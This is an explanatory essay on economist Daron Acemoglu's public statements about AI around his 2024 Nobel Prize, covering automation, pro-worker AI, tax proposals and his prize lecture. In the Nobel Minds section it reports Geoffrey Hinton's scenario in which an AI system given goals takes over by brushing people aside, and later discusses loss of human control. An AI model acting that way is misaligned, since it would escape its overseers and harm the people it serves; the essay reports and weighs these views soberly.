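# Daron Acemoglu's public statements on AI around his 2024 Nobel Prize

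## The 2024 economics prize and Acemoglu's earlier work on technology

Daron Acemoglu is a Turkish-born economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In October 2024 he won the Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, also of MIT and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and James Robinson of the University of Chicago. They won it for research on why some countries are rich and others poor, much of it about colonial history and the politics of reform. None of that research concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but Acemoglu had also spent years studying how machines affect jobs and wages, and in the weeks around the award he talked about AI as well as institutions.

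### The prize and the research behind it

The award's full name is the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel. Sweden's central bank founded it in 1968, so purists do not count it as a Nobel Prize, as CBS News noted in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology professors share Nobel Prize in economics* (2024). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences split 11 million kronor equally among the three men "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024).

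Institutions, in this usage, are the rules and norms that limit what people can do in politics and business. Inclusive institutions spread power, rights and opportunity broadly. Under them, most people can own property securely and expect equal treatment from the courts, and the majority has a say in government. Extractive institutions concentrate power and let a small group take income from everyone else.

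The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary for general readers, *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich and others poor* (2024), illustrates the difference with Nogales, a city divided by the border between Arizona and Mexico. People on both sides live in the same climate, eat similar food and often share ancestors. North of the border, residents can count on keeping what they invest, can vote out politicians they dislike, and are fairly well off. To the south, organised crime makes running a company risky, corrupt politicians are hard to remove, and residents are generally much poorer, though this is a relatively wealthy part of Mexico. The laureates trace the gap to the institutions of the Spanish colony that became Mexico and of the colonies that became the United States.

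One city proves little, so Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared former colonies across the world. Where the local population was large, or where malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers, few Europeans settled, and those in charge set up or kept extractive institutions to obtain silver, sugar and cheap labour. Where the land was sparsely populated and healthy for Europeans, they settled in large numbers and built institutions that served settlers like themselves. These institutions were inclusive only in a relative sense, since much of the native population did not survive colonisation. The laureates call the outcome a reversal of fortune. The academy's prize committee reports in its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) that, among former colonies, urbanisation 5 percentage points higher in 1500 is associated with income per head about a third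 lower at the end of the twentieth century. Countries that Europeans never colonised show no such reversal.

The laureates argue that inclusive institutions cause prosperity. To separate cause from effect, they used the death rates of early settlers, which shaped colonial institutions long before the modern incomes they wanted to explain. The method works only if those deaths affect today's incomes solely through institutions. Critics have pointed to other routes, such as the skills and education settlers brought with them, which may have made their colonies richer regardless of their institutions. The economist David Albouy challenged the mortality figures themselves, some of which are unreliable. The committee accepted enough of this criticism to advise taking the estimated size of the effect "with a grain of salt", but it still found strong evidence that institutions were a key mechanism.

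Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers keep institutions that leave the whole country poorer because neither side can make a believable promise. An elite that promises reform can go back on its word once protests die down, and a population that promises to compensate the elite for giving up power has no reason to do so once it has power. The old system therefore survives until a threat of revolution forces the elite to hand over power. The same model explains why rulers sometimes gain from blocking new technology.

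The laureates' historical work also uses technology to explain the reversal of fortune, which happened mainly after the industrial revolution. They argue that new inventions took hold only where institutions let the wider population benefit. Acemoglu's later work deals with a different danger, that powerful people will welcome a technology and steer it towards their own ends.

### Who chooses what technology does

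The prize committee did not cite that later work. Its bibliography contains two dozen of Acemoglu's publications, none of them about automation or AI. In announcing the award, MIT (2024) also described his research on automation separately, as a contribution to labour economics. But both lines of work concern who has the power to decide how a society divides its gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson ask that question of a thousand years of inventions in *Power and Progress* (2023). Watermills and windmills raised the productivity of medieval farming, but most of the peasants who did the work were neither free nor well paid. The surplus went to those who controlled the land, and some of it paid for cathedrals. MIT News reported in *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) that peasants in Britain saw no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300, and Johnson called every such cathedral "a symbol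 of despair and expropriation". The cotton gin in the American South and the first hundred years of English industrialisation are later examples. Output rose, sometimes dramatically, but most workers waited a very long time for a share.

Acemoglu and Johnson write that people today are far better off than their ancestors and that science and technology are a vital part of the reason, but they dispute the belief that the gains spread by themselves. Their example of gains that did spread is the car industry of the early twentieth century. Henry Ford's electrified assembly lines took over work that people had done by hand, but production on that scale also created jobs in the factories, among suppliers and in everything that people used cars for. The growing demand for labour raised wages. Trade unions grew strong enough to bargain with the industrialists, the vote spread, and governments began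 to tax profits and restrain monopolies. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, all of these conditions weakened after 1980, as American managers came to put shareholders first and to treat labour as a cost to cut.

Johnson and Acemoglu conclude from this history that people choose the direction of technology, meaning the uses for which they develop it, as distinct from how fast it advances. Acemoglu's later remarks about AI depend on this claim. The two economists give unusual weight to the visions of a few persuasive individuals in shaping that choice, and they admit that economists are generally more comfortable with large impersonal forces. In 2023 they thought that the leaders of the technology industry had chosen badly by pursuing machines that match human abilities. They preferred what they call machine usefulness, an older aim in computer science of building tools that make people more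 productive, including people without much education.

This kind of historical argument shows that new technology has enriched a few people for generations at a time, but not how much room there is to steer a particular technology. Answering that would require knowing how the industrial revolution would have gone under different owners, which we cannot observe.

### Automation, new tasks and so-so technology

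In Acemoglu's research on labour markets, automation means using machines or software for tasks that people used to do. It displaces the workers who specialised in those tasks. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which counteracts the displacement, and wages depend a good deal on the balance between the two.

*Nobel Laureate Acemoglu on Automation, Inequality, and the Future of Society* is a 2020 talk that a magazine republished on the day of the prize (Acemoglu, 2024). In it, Acemoglu said that for about four decades after the Second World War, new tasks in the United States roughly made up for displacement, and pay grew at similar rates for high-school dropouts and people with postgraduate degrees. In the three decades before the talk, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed down. The faster displacement did not bring a productivity boom. Growth in total factor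 productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell from 2 or 3 per cent a year in the middle of the twentieth century to around half a per cent.

"So-so technology" is Acemoglu's term for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity little. His stock example is the supermarket self-checkout kiosk. It replaces the cashier, customers scan their own goods without pay, and the shop's owners keep the savings. A highly productive machine also eliminates jobs, but it makes goods cheaper, and buyers spend the difference on other things that somebody has to produce. A kiosk has little of this effect.

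An obvious reply, which Brookings quoted from a report by an MIT task force on the future of work, is that kiosks probably raise productivity somewhat, or shops would keep their cashiers. That is fair, but a machine can be profitable for its owner without doing much for the economy. It may be taxed less than a worker or shift effort onto customers, and managers may also like that it can't join a union. The task force described the problem as a high ratio of displacement to productivity gains, which seems the more careful way to state Acemoglu's point.

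The best-known evidence on displacement comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared US local labour markets by how exposed their industries were to industrial robots. One more robot per 1,000 US workers was associated with 0.42% lower wages and an employment-to-population ratio 0.2 percentage points lower.

Acemoglu told Sara Brown, in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, that robots raise productivity and matter for growth but also destroy jobs. Robots are not so-so technology, which makes the job losses more awkward for optimists. He did not conclude that anyone should oppose robots, but said that automation has to come together with other technologies that create work.

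These findings may not fully apply to AI. In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (2023), Acemoglu told a US Senate forum that automation explained about 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States, but he acknowledged that most of his evidence came from digital technology before AI. His early evidence on AI included a study of the late 2010s, which found that workplaces with tasks AI could take over adopted it first and reduced their hiring. He also doubted that automation with AI would bring a huge productivity boom, because the tools could take over only part of what people do. In 2024, he turned this reasoning into a numerical estimate.

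### Pro-worker AI

As an alternative, Acemoglu proposes pro-worker AI, which is built to give workers better information and wider abilities instead of replacing them. *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, a 2023 policy memo by Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor, describes an electrician who meets a fault too rare for her to recognise. An AI system trained on thousands of similar repairs could suggest what to look for, and she would then fix the fault herself. With the same kind of help, nurses could diagnose routine illnesses that now wait for a doctor. This help makes the work more expert, and workers can charge more for it.

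Acemoglu and colleagues could cite some experiments. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became about 14% more productive, and beginners reached in three months a standard that had taken others ten. In a trial of office writing tasks, access to ChatGPT helped the weakest writers most. These results are encouraging, but they concern speed and quality, while the argument is about pay and employment. An employer whose agents work faster can give them harder problems or hire fewer agents. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that all the tools in these studies both automate and augment work.

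It can be hard to tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. After the prize, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson returned to the definition in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), where they count a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. After reading the paper, the economist Joshua Gans complained that he still did not know what pro-worker AI was. His objection has force, because a government must be able to recognise such tools in order to subsidise them.

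Acemoglu and colleagues were firmer in rejecting the idea that AI will reduce inequality by taking the jobs of well-paid accountants and financial analysts. Accountants who lose their jobs look for other ones and compete with people who earned less to begin with, whose wages then fall. According to the memo, earlier waves of office software had this effect and did not reduce inequality.

### What Acemoglu wanted governments to do

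By October 2024 Acemoglu had already proposed several policies. In the 2023 memo he, Autor and Johnson asked the US government to tax the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment and algorithms at equal rates. Acemoglu told the Senate forum that firms and workers together faced a tax burden of 25–30% on labour, against about 5% on investment in equipment and computers. Congress could close the gap by cutting payroll taxes or by raising taxes on capital and corporate income. In the memo, the three economists also called for limits on workplace surveillance, through the federal workplace health and safety agency, and for public funding of research on AI that complements human workers. They did not expect private companies to fund enough of this research. They also proposed a federal centre of AI expertise to advise regulators and help schools and hospitals judge which products were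 worth buying.

The tax proposal is the most concrete of these, and it does not depend on anyone's definition of pro-worker AI. It would remove a subsidy for automation and let employers decide how to respond. The research money is harder to direct, as Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledged. They suggested starting with education, health care and skilled trades, where they saw plenty of useful things to build.

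In March 2024, Acemoglu and Johnson proposed in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They argued that platforms that depend on advertising need to hold people's attention, and that outrage does this well. AI, they said, would make this business even more profitable and draw effort away from tools that help workers. They intended the tax mainly to push companies towards subscriptions, not to raise money.

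In *What is a digital ad tax?*, Brookings warned that platforms might pass the cost of such a tax on to advertisers, including small local businesses, and keep their business model. A tax on revenue also takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A 3% levy takes a fifth of the profit of a company that earns $15 on every $100 of sales. Acemoglu and Johnson chose to tax revenue because large multinationals can easily move profits to tax havens.

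In the week of the announcement Brown and Mayor (2024), in *Insights from MIT's newest Nobel laureates on AI, labor, and more*, presented several of these proposals to readers of MIT's business school alongside the news of the prize. Acemoglu's own appearances at the announcement and in the week of the ceremony fall on five dates in 2024, with press interviews between and just after them:

- 14 October: the announcement, when the academy and reporters in Stockholm reached him by telephone in Athens.
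- 6 December: spoken remarks in Stockholm.
- 8 December: the prize lecture, which included a diagram of how technology and institutions limit what two groups can gain.
- 9 December: further spoken remarks in Stockholm.
- 10 December: the day of the award ceremony.

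## Spoken remarks on democracy, jobs and control of AI

When the academy telephoned Acemoglu on 14 October 2024, he told the committee and the reporters on the line that he was astonished, and then talked mostly about democracy. He said that the laureates' research broadly favours democracy, but that it is "not a panacea" and that introducing elections sometimes creates conflict. He added, on the sidelines of a conference in Athens, that support for democracy was at an all-time low, especially in the United States but also in Greece, Britain and France. *Nobel economics prize goes to 3 economists* (Associated Press, 2024) includes both sets of remarks, but its only comment on AI is from Johnson.

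Acemoglu raised AI that day in a telephone interview with Adam Smith, who talks to new laureates for the Nobel Prize's podcast. According to the summary of Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024), he feared that misuse of AI could result in a two-tier society. He told the Economics Observatory, a British economics website, that he was "hopeful, but pessimistic". He saw AI in the hands of "a very small cadre of like-minded, non-democratic and dangerous people", and said it risked increasing inequality, working against democracy and creating the same two-tier society. He thought people could still redirect AI to benefit workers and citizens, but that this would not happen automatically.

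Acemoglu seems to have had in mind misuse by the people who already control AI. In discussions of AI risk, "misuse" usually means that criminals or hostile states get hold of a powerful tool.

### Good jobs and support for democracy

Hours after the announcement, Acemoglu and Johnson held a press conference for MIT. Brown and Mayor reported that Acemoglu said, "We are in the age of AI," but remained convinced that human productivity and ingenuity were key to whether countries flourish. His case for pro-worker AI depends on this belief, because if machines could soon do every job better than people, there would be little point in designing them to make people's skills more valuable.

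Most of his other remarks were about why voters had lost faith in democracy. He said people in industrialised countries had become much more willing to accept a dictatorship or military rule, at least partly because they were disappointed. Democracy had promised everyone a voice and a share of prosperity and had not kept the promise, particularly for people at the lower end of the labour market. Brown (2024), in *Democracy is in a 'tough stretch'*, also reported the research he relied on, which found that countries that become democratic generally grow faster after a couple of years and invest more in education and health, and that democracies win more support when they deliver clean government, shared prosperity and good public services.

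That research strongly supports his claim that performance matters, but it is not specific to technology, since a corrupt government or a failing health service could disappoint voters just as much. At the same press conference, Johnson blamed automation, globalisation and the decline of trade unions for four decades of pressure on the middle class. AI came up as something that could make an existing problem worse.

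When someone asked how people could preserve democratic institutions, Acemoglu told them to walk away from social media and other media that try to polarise them. Only by refusing to reward these companies, he said, "can we actually fix the system". This is odd advice from an economist, because one person who leaves a platform loses contact with friends and makes no difference to the company, so the plan works only if many people leave. The tax on digital advertising that he and Johnson had proposed in March would not depend on users' willpower.

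Johnson talked about AI more that day than Acemoglu did. "AI could go either way," he told the Associated Press. It could make people more skilled, let them do more tasks and raise their pay. Or it could be another wave of automation that pushes what is left of the middle class to the bottom, in which case "you're not going to like the political outcomes". In a longer interview for the American radio programme Marketplace, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on AI and the workforce* (Brancaccio, Rosas and Schroeder, 2024), Johnson said that he did not want to stop AI and did not think anyone could stop a technology. He wanted to redirect it towards inventions that raise the productivity of people with less education, and away from enriching a few people who already run very large companies.

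Acemoglu said AI could, for example, train people quickly in a new skill, help electricians work more safely on clean energy systems, or help skilled tradespeople in construction manage their workloads. He thought the technology industry had not concentrated on such tools because digital advertising was an easier way to make money. He also wanted a reasonable regulatory framework, but observed that the United States usually waits for a disaster before it regulates. He cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, as a regulator that came too late but still did a good job.

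Brancaccio told Johnson that new jobs have to arrive soon, because nobody who loses a job in mid-career takes comfort from the prospect that a grandchild will have a wonderful one. Johnson agreed. He said that in the north of England the good jobs of the Industrial Revolution arrived 60 years later, and that people who heard that today would "look for alternatives" to the political system. In Johnson's account, AI affects democracy mainly by changing who has a good job, because people without one stop believing that the system delivers.

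Johnson's slogan for the whole research programme, repeated through the day, was "more good jobs". It is a goal and not yet a method, as he more or less admitted when he told Geoff Bennett of the American broadcaster PBS that the problem was simple to state and very hard to solve. He also told Bennett that AI offered an opportunity to do better, but that the country had not yet taken it. A point he made in his own telephone interview with Adam Smith, *Simon Johnson* (2024), links this to the prize. He said that who makes the decisions about new technology depends on how inclusive a society is, and that those decisions can in turn make it more or less inclusive.

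### Who will be in control

The laureates met again in Stockholm in December. On the 6th Acemoglu recorded an *Interview with 2024 Economics Laureate Daron Acemoglu* (2024), which the prize committee listed under prosperity and institutions. The questions in Johnson's interview the same day ranged from his childhood to his tennis. On 9 December, six laureates argued at length about AI in the television discussion *Nobel Minds*, recorded in the library of the Royal Palace.

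Acemoglu and Robinson were there for economics. Geoffrey Hinton had shared the physics prize for work that laid the foundations of machine learning with neural networks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and David Baker had shared the chemistry prize, Hassabis for a program that predicts protein shapes and Baker for designing new proteins. Gary Ruvkun had shared the medicine prize for work on how genes are regulated. The note-taking service Coconote has a machine-made transcript without speakers' names, so readers can tell who is talking only when somebody uses a name or the speaker mentions his own work.

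Hinton argued that GPT-4, then a leading language model, already held far more knowledge than any person, with about a trillion connections against 100 trillion in a human brain. He called it "a not very good expert at everything". He said all the leading experts he knew expected machines to become more intelligent than people in general and disagreed only about when. He added that nobody knew whether people could stay in charge of something more intelligent than themselves, and he wanted a great deal of research on that immediately. He had made the same plea in October, in the telephone interview on the Nobel Prize's page *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and said he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously.

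Hassabis thought Hinton was overrating the systems of the day, which were still weak at planning, reasoning and creativity. But he expected them to improve rapidly and said the outcome would depend on how people designed and deployed them. Ruvkun pointed out that people make things up too. Another laureate was unworried because cars, planes and calculators have long outdone us without anyone losing control, but someone immediately replied that a plane has a pilot.

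The presenter then asked the two economists where they stood. One, possibly Robinson, answered that people were "incredibly underrated", because they adapt quickly and learn in groups, and that he would worry about "those people controlling AI before AI itself turning on us". Acemoglu certainly holds this view, since he expressed the same worry about a small group controlling AI when he spoke to the Economics Observatory.

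The reply is an incomplete argument against Hinton. Collective learning explains a good deal of people's success, but machines might learn collectively too. The reply is a stronger argument that misuse by people comes before a takeover by machines, because people can already do harm with AI systems that obey them, whereas a takeover requires systems that did not exist in 2024.

Hinton more or less accepted that order. He distinguished a short-term risk from "bad actors", which he called much more urgent, from the long-term risk that AI systems would take over. The short-term dangers he listed were autonomous weapons, cybercrime, new pathogens, fake videos and surveillance. He expected little international cooperation on these, since the big defence departments were all developing such weapons and the European Union had exempted military uses from its rules on AI. He said an AI system could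 take over without hating anyone, if people gave it goals and let it act in the world, and it worked out that it could achieve those goals better by brushing people aside. He thought governments would cooperate to prevent this because none of them wants it to happen, including China's, where the Communist Party wants to be in control itself.

Hinton and Acemoglu agreed that harm by people was the nearer danger, but Hinton meant mainly armies and criminals, while Acemoglu meant those who own and direct the technology. They differed more about whether humans can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Who those humans are matters a great deal if they can keep control, but otherwise the owners lose it along with everyone else. The two dangers may also share a cause, because a handful of companies answerable to nobody could take risks with safety that the public would refuse.

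One panel member raised the power of technology companies, asking whether people could trust them, "which are extremely concentrated", if they could not trust energy, pharmaceutical or tobacco companies. The laureate he was asking protested that he did not work for a technology company. Hassabis, who ran one, was also present, but the conversation moved on to vaccines.

Hassabis had answered a related question earlier, about who had any incentive to regulate AI when governments were struggling to keep up and companies wanted to make money. He accepted that there was a coordination problem and said it needed international cooperation, which leading researchers and laboratories should demand. He thought there were "a few years to get our act together". He welcomed the recent government summits on AI safety and wanted faster and more intense discussion. He takes the dangers seriously, but his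 position leaves much of the initiative with the laboratories, while Acemoglu wants citizens and workers to have more of a say.

A student asked how AI could promote democracy and equality. One of the two economists replied that AI is a tool for information and would do most good if it gave everybody reliable information they could use, "not just for somebody sitting at top to manipulate others". The economist said citizens could use it to take part in politics and workers of different skills could use it in their jobs, but such tools were still far from widely available.

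When the presenter asked what inclusive institutions consisted of, Acemoglu said that a constitution with a free press and independent courts was not enough. Governments sometimes change constitutions "just like shirts", and nobody enforces a constitution unless the population has power of its own. Any rules for AI would face the same problem. Robinson said AI could help Africa develop, but institutions, politics and trust would all have to change first. Hassabis was more hopeful, saying that AI could make it cheaper to understand proteins, so charities could afford research on neglected tropical diseases that drug companies find unprofitable.

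### Whether new jobs come by themselves

The presenter doubted that technology had ever caused mass displacement of workers. One of the two economists said it had in the early Industrial Revolution, when new machines were "all about automation" and some people's real wages fell to a third of their previous level within 20 years. The presenter replied that things got better in the end. The answer was that they did, but that "the technology changed" and it took 90 years.

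In October, Johnson had said 60 years. Both figures are longer than a working life, and the number depends on when one starts counting and what one considers a good job.

Acemoglu distinguished two views of how society adapts to disruptive technology. In the first, the system adjusts without any effort from policymakers, scientists or engineers. In the second, people have to work at it, using scientific knowledge to create new tasks and expand what workers can do. He thought history contradicted the first view. When the presenter mentioned that printing put copyists out of work and then created jobs in publishing, Acemoglu pointed to the United States, where people without college degrees, roughly half the population, saw almost no growth in real income from 1980 until about 2015. New jobs did appear in the 1990s and 2000s, but mostly for people with postgraduate degrees and specialised knowledge.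 He admitted to exaggerating a little.

The history shows convincingly that an adjustment can take generations and leave half a country without the benefits. It is less clear that deliberate choice ended the bad period. An optimist could say that inventors and employers found new uses for labour because it was profitable, so the adjustment was automatic but slow. Acemoglu would need to show that unions, reformers or governments changed both what people invented and how they divided the proceeds. He and Johnson attempt this in *Power and Progress*, but a television discussion left no room for it.

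Hinton, who is not an economist, made the sharpest prediction. He said a huge increase in productivity ought to make everybody better off, because there would be more goods and services to go round. But in a capitalist society he expected the gains to go to the big companies and the rich. The gap between them and the people who lost their jobs would then widen and become "fertile ground for fascism". This is close to what Johnson had said about jobs and political outcomes, but Hinton, unlike Acemoglu, took the productivity boom for granted. Hassabis called the wide distribution of AI's benefits a problem for society and not a technological one. Acemoglu would disagree at least that the problem isn't technological, since he thinks the design of a technology helps determine who gains from it.

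### The banquet speech and the question of control since

Acemoglu spoke for all three economics laureates at the banquet on 10 December. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he said their research showed that inclusive institutions contribute to shared prosperity, and that 25 years after they began it, those institutions were in danger. He said support for democracy was "at a modern low", a more careful phrase than the "all-time low" of October. He listed a warming climate, new global power relations, ageing populations and, "perhaps most importantly", AI, which "now promises to disrupt everything, everywhere, all at once".

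Acemoglu's strong language is compatible with his doubt that AI would bring a productivity boom. If AI turns out to be a so-so technology, it can disrupt a society without producing the wealth to pay for dealing with the disruption.

Acemoglu then warned that shared prosperity would not survive if the powerful trampled on people's rights in the name of progress, if the privileged came to see everyone else as dispensable, or if the elite convinced themselves "that only their ideas and talent matter". He named no company or industry, but he had just been speaking of AI, and he and Johnson make the same complaint about technology industry leaders in their book. His audience included the Swedish royal family and many prizewinners, so he may have meant the third condition for them as well. He ended by hoping that people could build better institutions and "choose a direction for technology that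 creates more good jobs", repeating Johnson's slogan.

The speech did not mention machines escaping human control. Acemoglu has since used the phrase "loss of control over artificial intelligence" in an interview for *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. He was listing the dangers he thinks Donald Trump poses, which also included the death of American democracy, the collapse of the world order and international wars. In that context, the phrase probably means that governments and citizens would lose control of AI and of the people who run it. He may also have meant rogue machines, but the remark is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

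Two public statements are better evidence. In September 2025 AI Red Lines, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, named Acemoglu and Hinton among more than 200 signatories. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that the campaign's statement refers to experts who expect "meaningful human control" to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. A month later both men signed a shorter and more drastic text, according to Business Today's *'Father of AI' Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised it. The text, which the Center for AI Safety reprinted, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely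 and controllably".

Acemoglu has moved some way towards Hinton, at least in what he is willing to demand, since he would hardly have signed the second statement if he thought the loss of human control fanciful. We can't tell from his signature how likely he thinks a takeover is, or whether he now fears it more than he fears the owners of AI. The demand for public support would appeal to him on democratic grounds alone. His older worry about centralised control has not gone away. In July 2026, he and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed whether open-source models make it less of a danger, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026).

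## The prize lecture: AI as a choice that institutions shape

Acemoglu gave his prize lecture, *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2024), at Stockholm University on 8 December. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) had scheduled Hinton that morning to talk about Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, and Hassabis to talk about using AI to speed up science. Most of Acemoglu's slides cover colonial history and the theory of institutions, and only two, near the end, cover digital technology and AI. In June 2025 the *American Economic Review* published a longer version of the lecture, *Nobel Lecture* (2025), which adds equations. In both versions he tries to fit his research on why countries are rich or poor and on who gains from machines into a single diagram.

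### A curve for two groups

Acemoglu calls the diagram the utility-technology possibilities frontier. "Utility" is the economist's word for how well off people are. The diagram represents a society with only two groups, rich and poor, in which the rich start with more political power. The horizontal axis shows how well off the poor are, and the vertical axis shows the same for the rich. Only some combinations are possible, and the frontier is the curve that marks the best of them.

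Society can move along this curve. If trade unions grow weaker, employers keep more of what their firms earn, so the rich gain and the poor lose. A change in what people find acceptable can have the same effect. Acemoglu cites his research with two colleagues suggesting that chief executives who believe in putting shareholders first, often because a business school taught them to, pay lower wages. The choice of technology matters too, because automation raises the return on capital, and the rich own most capital.

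The whole curve can also shift. When people can keep what they build and anyone may compete, they invest and invent more, which moves the curve outward, so both groups could be better off. Monopoly, forced labour and confiscation move it inward.

The curve bends back at its ends. An elite that takes too much discourages everyone else from working, and eventually has less itself. With the parameters Acemoglu uses for his illustrations, the elite does best by seizing half of what workers earn. If it takes more, both groups lose. Similarly, output can fall if firms automate everything they can, because machines end up doing tasks that people would do better.

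### Why rulers refuse a richer society

Acemoglu gives two main reasons why a ruling group might block a change that would move the curve outward. He calls the first "economic losers". The elite would get a smaller share of a larger total, and it has no good way to collect compensation from the winners. In South Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century, for example, many Black farmers began to prosper by selling their crops. British and Dutch colonists did not want the competition. Above all, they wanted cheap labour for their own farms and mines, which independent farmers had no reason to supply. The colonists adopted a policy of taking the farmers' land.

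The second reason, "political losers", applies even when the elite could collect a good share of the gains. A new technology may unsettle the country or enrich a rival group, and the elite may then lose the power to collect anything. The rulers of the Habsburg and Russian empires thought railways and factories would lead to revolution. Friedrich von Gentz, an influential Habsburg official, said the rulers did not want the masses to become well-off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

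Acemoglu expresses the second reason as a formula, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year if it blocks a new technology. If it allows the technology, it receives 12 a year, but there is a 50% chance that it loses power after the first year and receives only 6 a year after that. The formula divides the yearly gain from allowing the technology (2) by the chance of losing power times the yearly loss that would follow (0.5 × 6, since income would fall from 12 to 6), which gives two-thirds. An elite that values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's will therefore block the technology.

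Patience makes rulers more conservative here, rather than encouraging investment as it usually does, because patient rulers care more about the years after they might lose power. But if the chance of losing power were one in three or lower, this elite would accept the technology no matter how patient it was. Acemoglu infers that reform may sometimes be more likely when rulers feel safe than in turbulent times, which is discouraging if AI brings turbulence.

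### The two slides on digital technology and AI

Acemoglu redefines his two groups for the digital age. The "poor" are now workers with low or middling education, and the "rich" are now owners of capital, managers and highly skilled workers.

His first slide on the subject describes two steps since about 1980. Workers first lost bargaining power, as unions declined and business lobbies became better organised, and society moved along the curve in favour of the rich. Companies and inventors then put more effort into automation, which tilted the curve itself, so that the rich could gain more and the poor lost further ground. His evidence for the second step is the estimate he had already given the Senate, that automation explains 50–70% of the change in the American wage structure.

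The second slide adds two possible futures. Pro-worker AI, which makes workers more capable, would move the curve outward and spread the gains more evenly. Excessive automation would move it inward.

The diagram has no scale. The figures below are invented, and might stand for yearly income per person in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | Workers | Owners, managers and professionals |
|---|---|---|
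| Starting point | 50 | 50 |
| Workers lose bargaining power | 40 | 60 |
| Technology tilts towards automation | 34 | 72 |
| Excessive automation with AI | 25 | 57 |
| Pro-worker AI | 60 | 54 |

Both columns follow the order of the axis labels in the published diagram. Workers do best with pro-worker AI and worst with excessive automation. More surprisingly, once technology favors the rich, they lose 15 if society goes on to automate excessively, so their interests as a group cannot explain why it would.

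Acemoglu's main explanation is ideology. He writes that technology leaders were predisposed to see workers as "dispensable and fallible", and people who think this may automate more than is profitable. He also treats the belief that general human-level AI is possible and desirable as partly a choice about whom machines should replace, not just a result of scientific progress. His other explanation is that, even without this ideology, a firm may install a machine that is no better than its workers because it doesn't have to share profits with a machine.

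The table also shows why pro-worker AI would be hard to bring about. Pro-worker AI leaves the rich better off than they were at the start, but worse off than in any of the other situations, including excessive automation. In a move there from the tilted economy, the rich lose 18 and workers gain 26. With these numbers workers could compensate the rich and still come out ahead, but the diagram gives only the order of the outcomes, so we can't tell whether this would hold in a real economy. The rich would also have to trust the promise of compensation. By the logic of Acemoglu's lecture, many of the people who now direct AI would be economic losers in the future he wants, and we should expect them to resist it.

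Acemoglu calls automation "excessive" when companies use machines where people would be more productive at current wages and prices, and he thinks the danger is greatest if they replace workers before AI is ready. Replacing a worker is not excessive in this sense if an AI system does the job better and more cheaply. The curve could then move outward while tilting further against workers, who might be no better off, though society would have more to share with them. Acemoglu did not draw a separate curve for this case, although he wrote on the slide that AI was intensifying the earlier trends. This case seems to me the most important omission from the diagram, because it calls for different policies.

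### Colonies, factories and algorithms

A critical juncture, in Acemoglu's work with Robinson, is a period of disruption in which small differences in institutions have large, lasting effects. Differences in disease between places mattered much less before Europeans without immunity arrived, but then they shaped colonial institutions. Institutional differences between Mexico and the United States had not caused a big gap in prosperity before the nineteenth century, when they began to affect whether a country built railways and factories.

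A juncture can have more than one outcome. In the United States after the Civil War, a few firms such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel came to dominate their industries and gained political power. Acemoglu thinks the country could have ended up like medieval Venice, where a few patrician families monopolised trade and then politics. Reformers instead passed antitrust laws, introduced a federal income tax and gave workers more room to bargain.

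Acemoglu suggests that AI may be another such juncture, after colonialism and industrialisation. A society could end up on the outer curve or the inner one, depending on whether it has the right rules and incentives.

America around 1900 seems to me the closest of his examples to AI. Habsburg officials feared the new machines and tried to keep them out, whereas the leaders of AI companies want their products everywhere. The American industrialists also welcomed new technology and grew powerful through it. The reformers had to change how power and profit were distributed.

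Johnson drew the historical parallel more plainly that afternoon. His slides, *Disease Environments, the Mortality of Europeans, and the Creation of Institutions* (2024), begin with North and South Korea, then turn to the death rates of European settlers. Near the end, he observes that Europeans conquered the world with a few dozen small ships. According to MIT Sloan's *Drawing a line from colonialism to artificial intelligence*, he told the audience that today's machines dwarf anything in history, but that "new technology does not necessarily benefit everyone".

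His starkest example is the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning raw cotton that made an extractive institution, slavery, more profitable. Johnson (2025) gives the figures in his own *Nobel Lecture*. Britain imported about 2,000 tons of raw cotton in 1772 and 45,200 tons in 1816, with much of the increase coming from the United States. The gin made it possible to process cotton grown far inland, and slaveholders forced roughly a million people to move to what became the Deep South. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from just under 700,000 in 1790 to 3.95 million in 1860.

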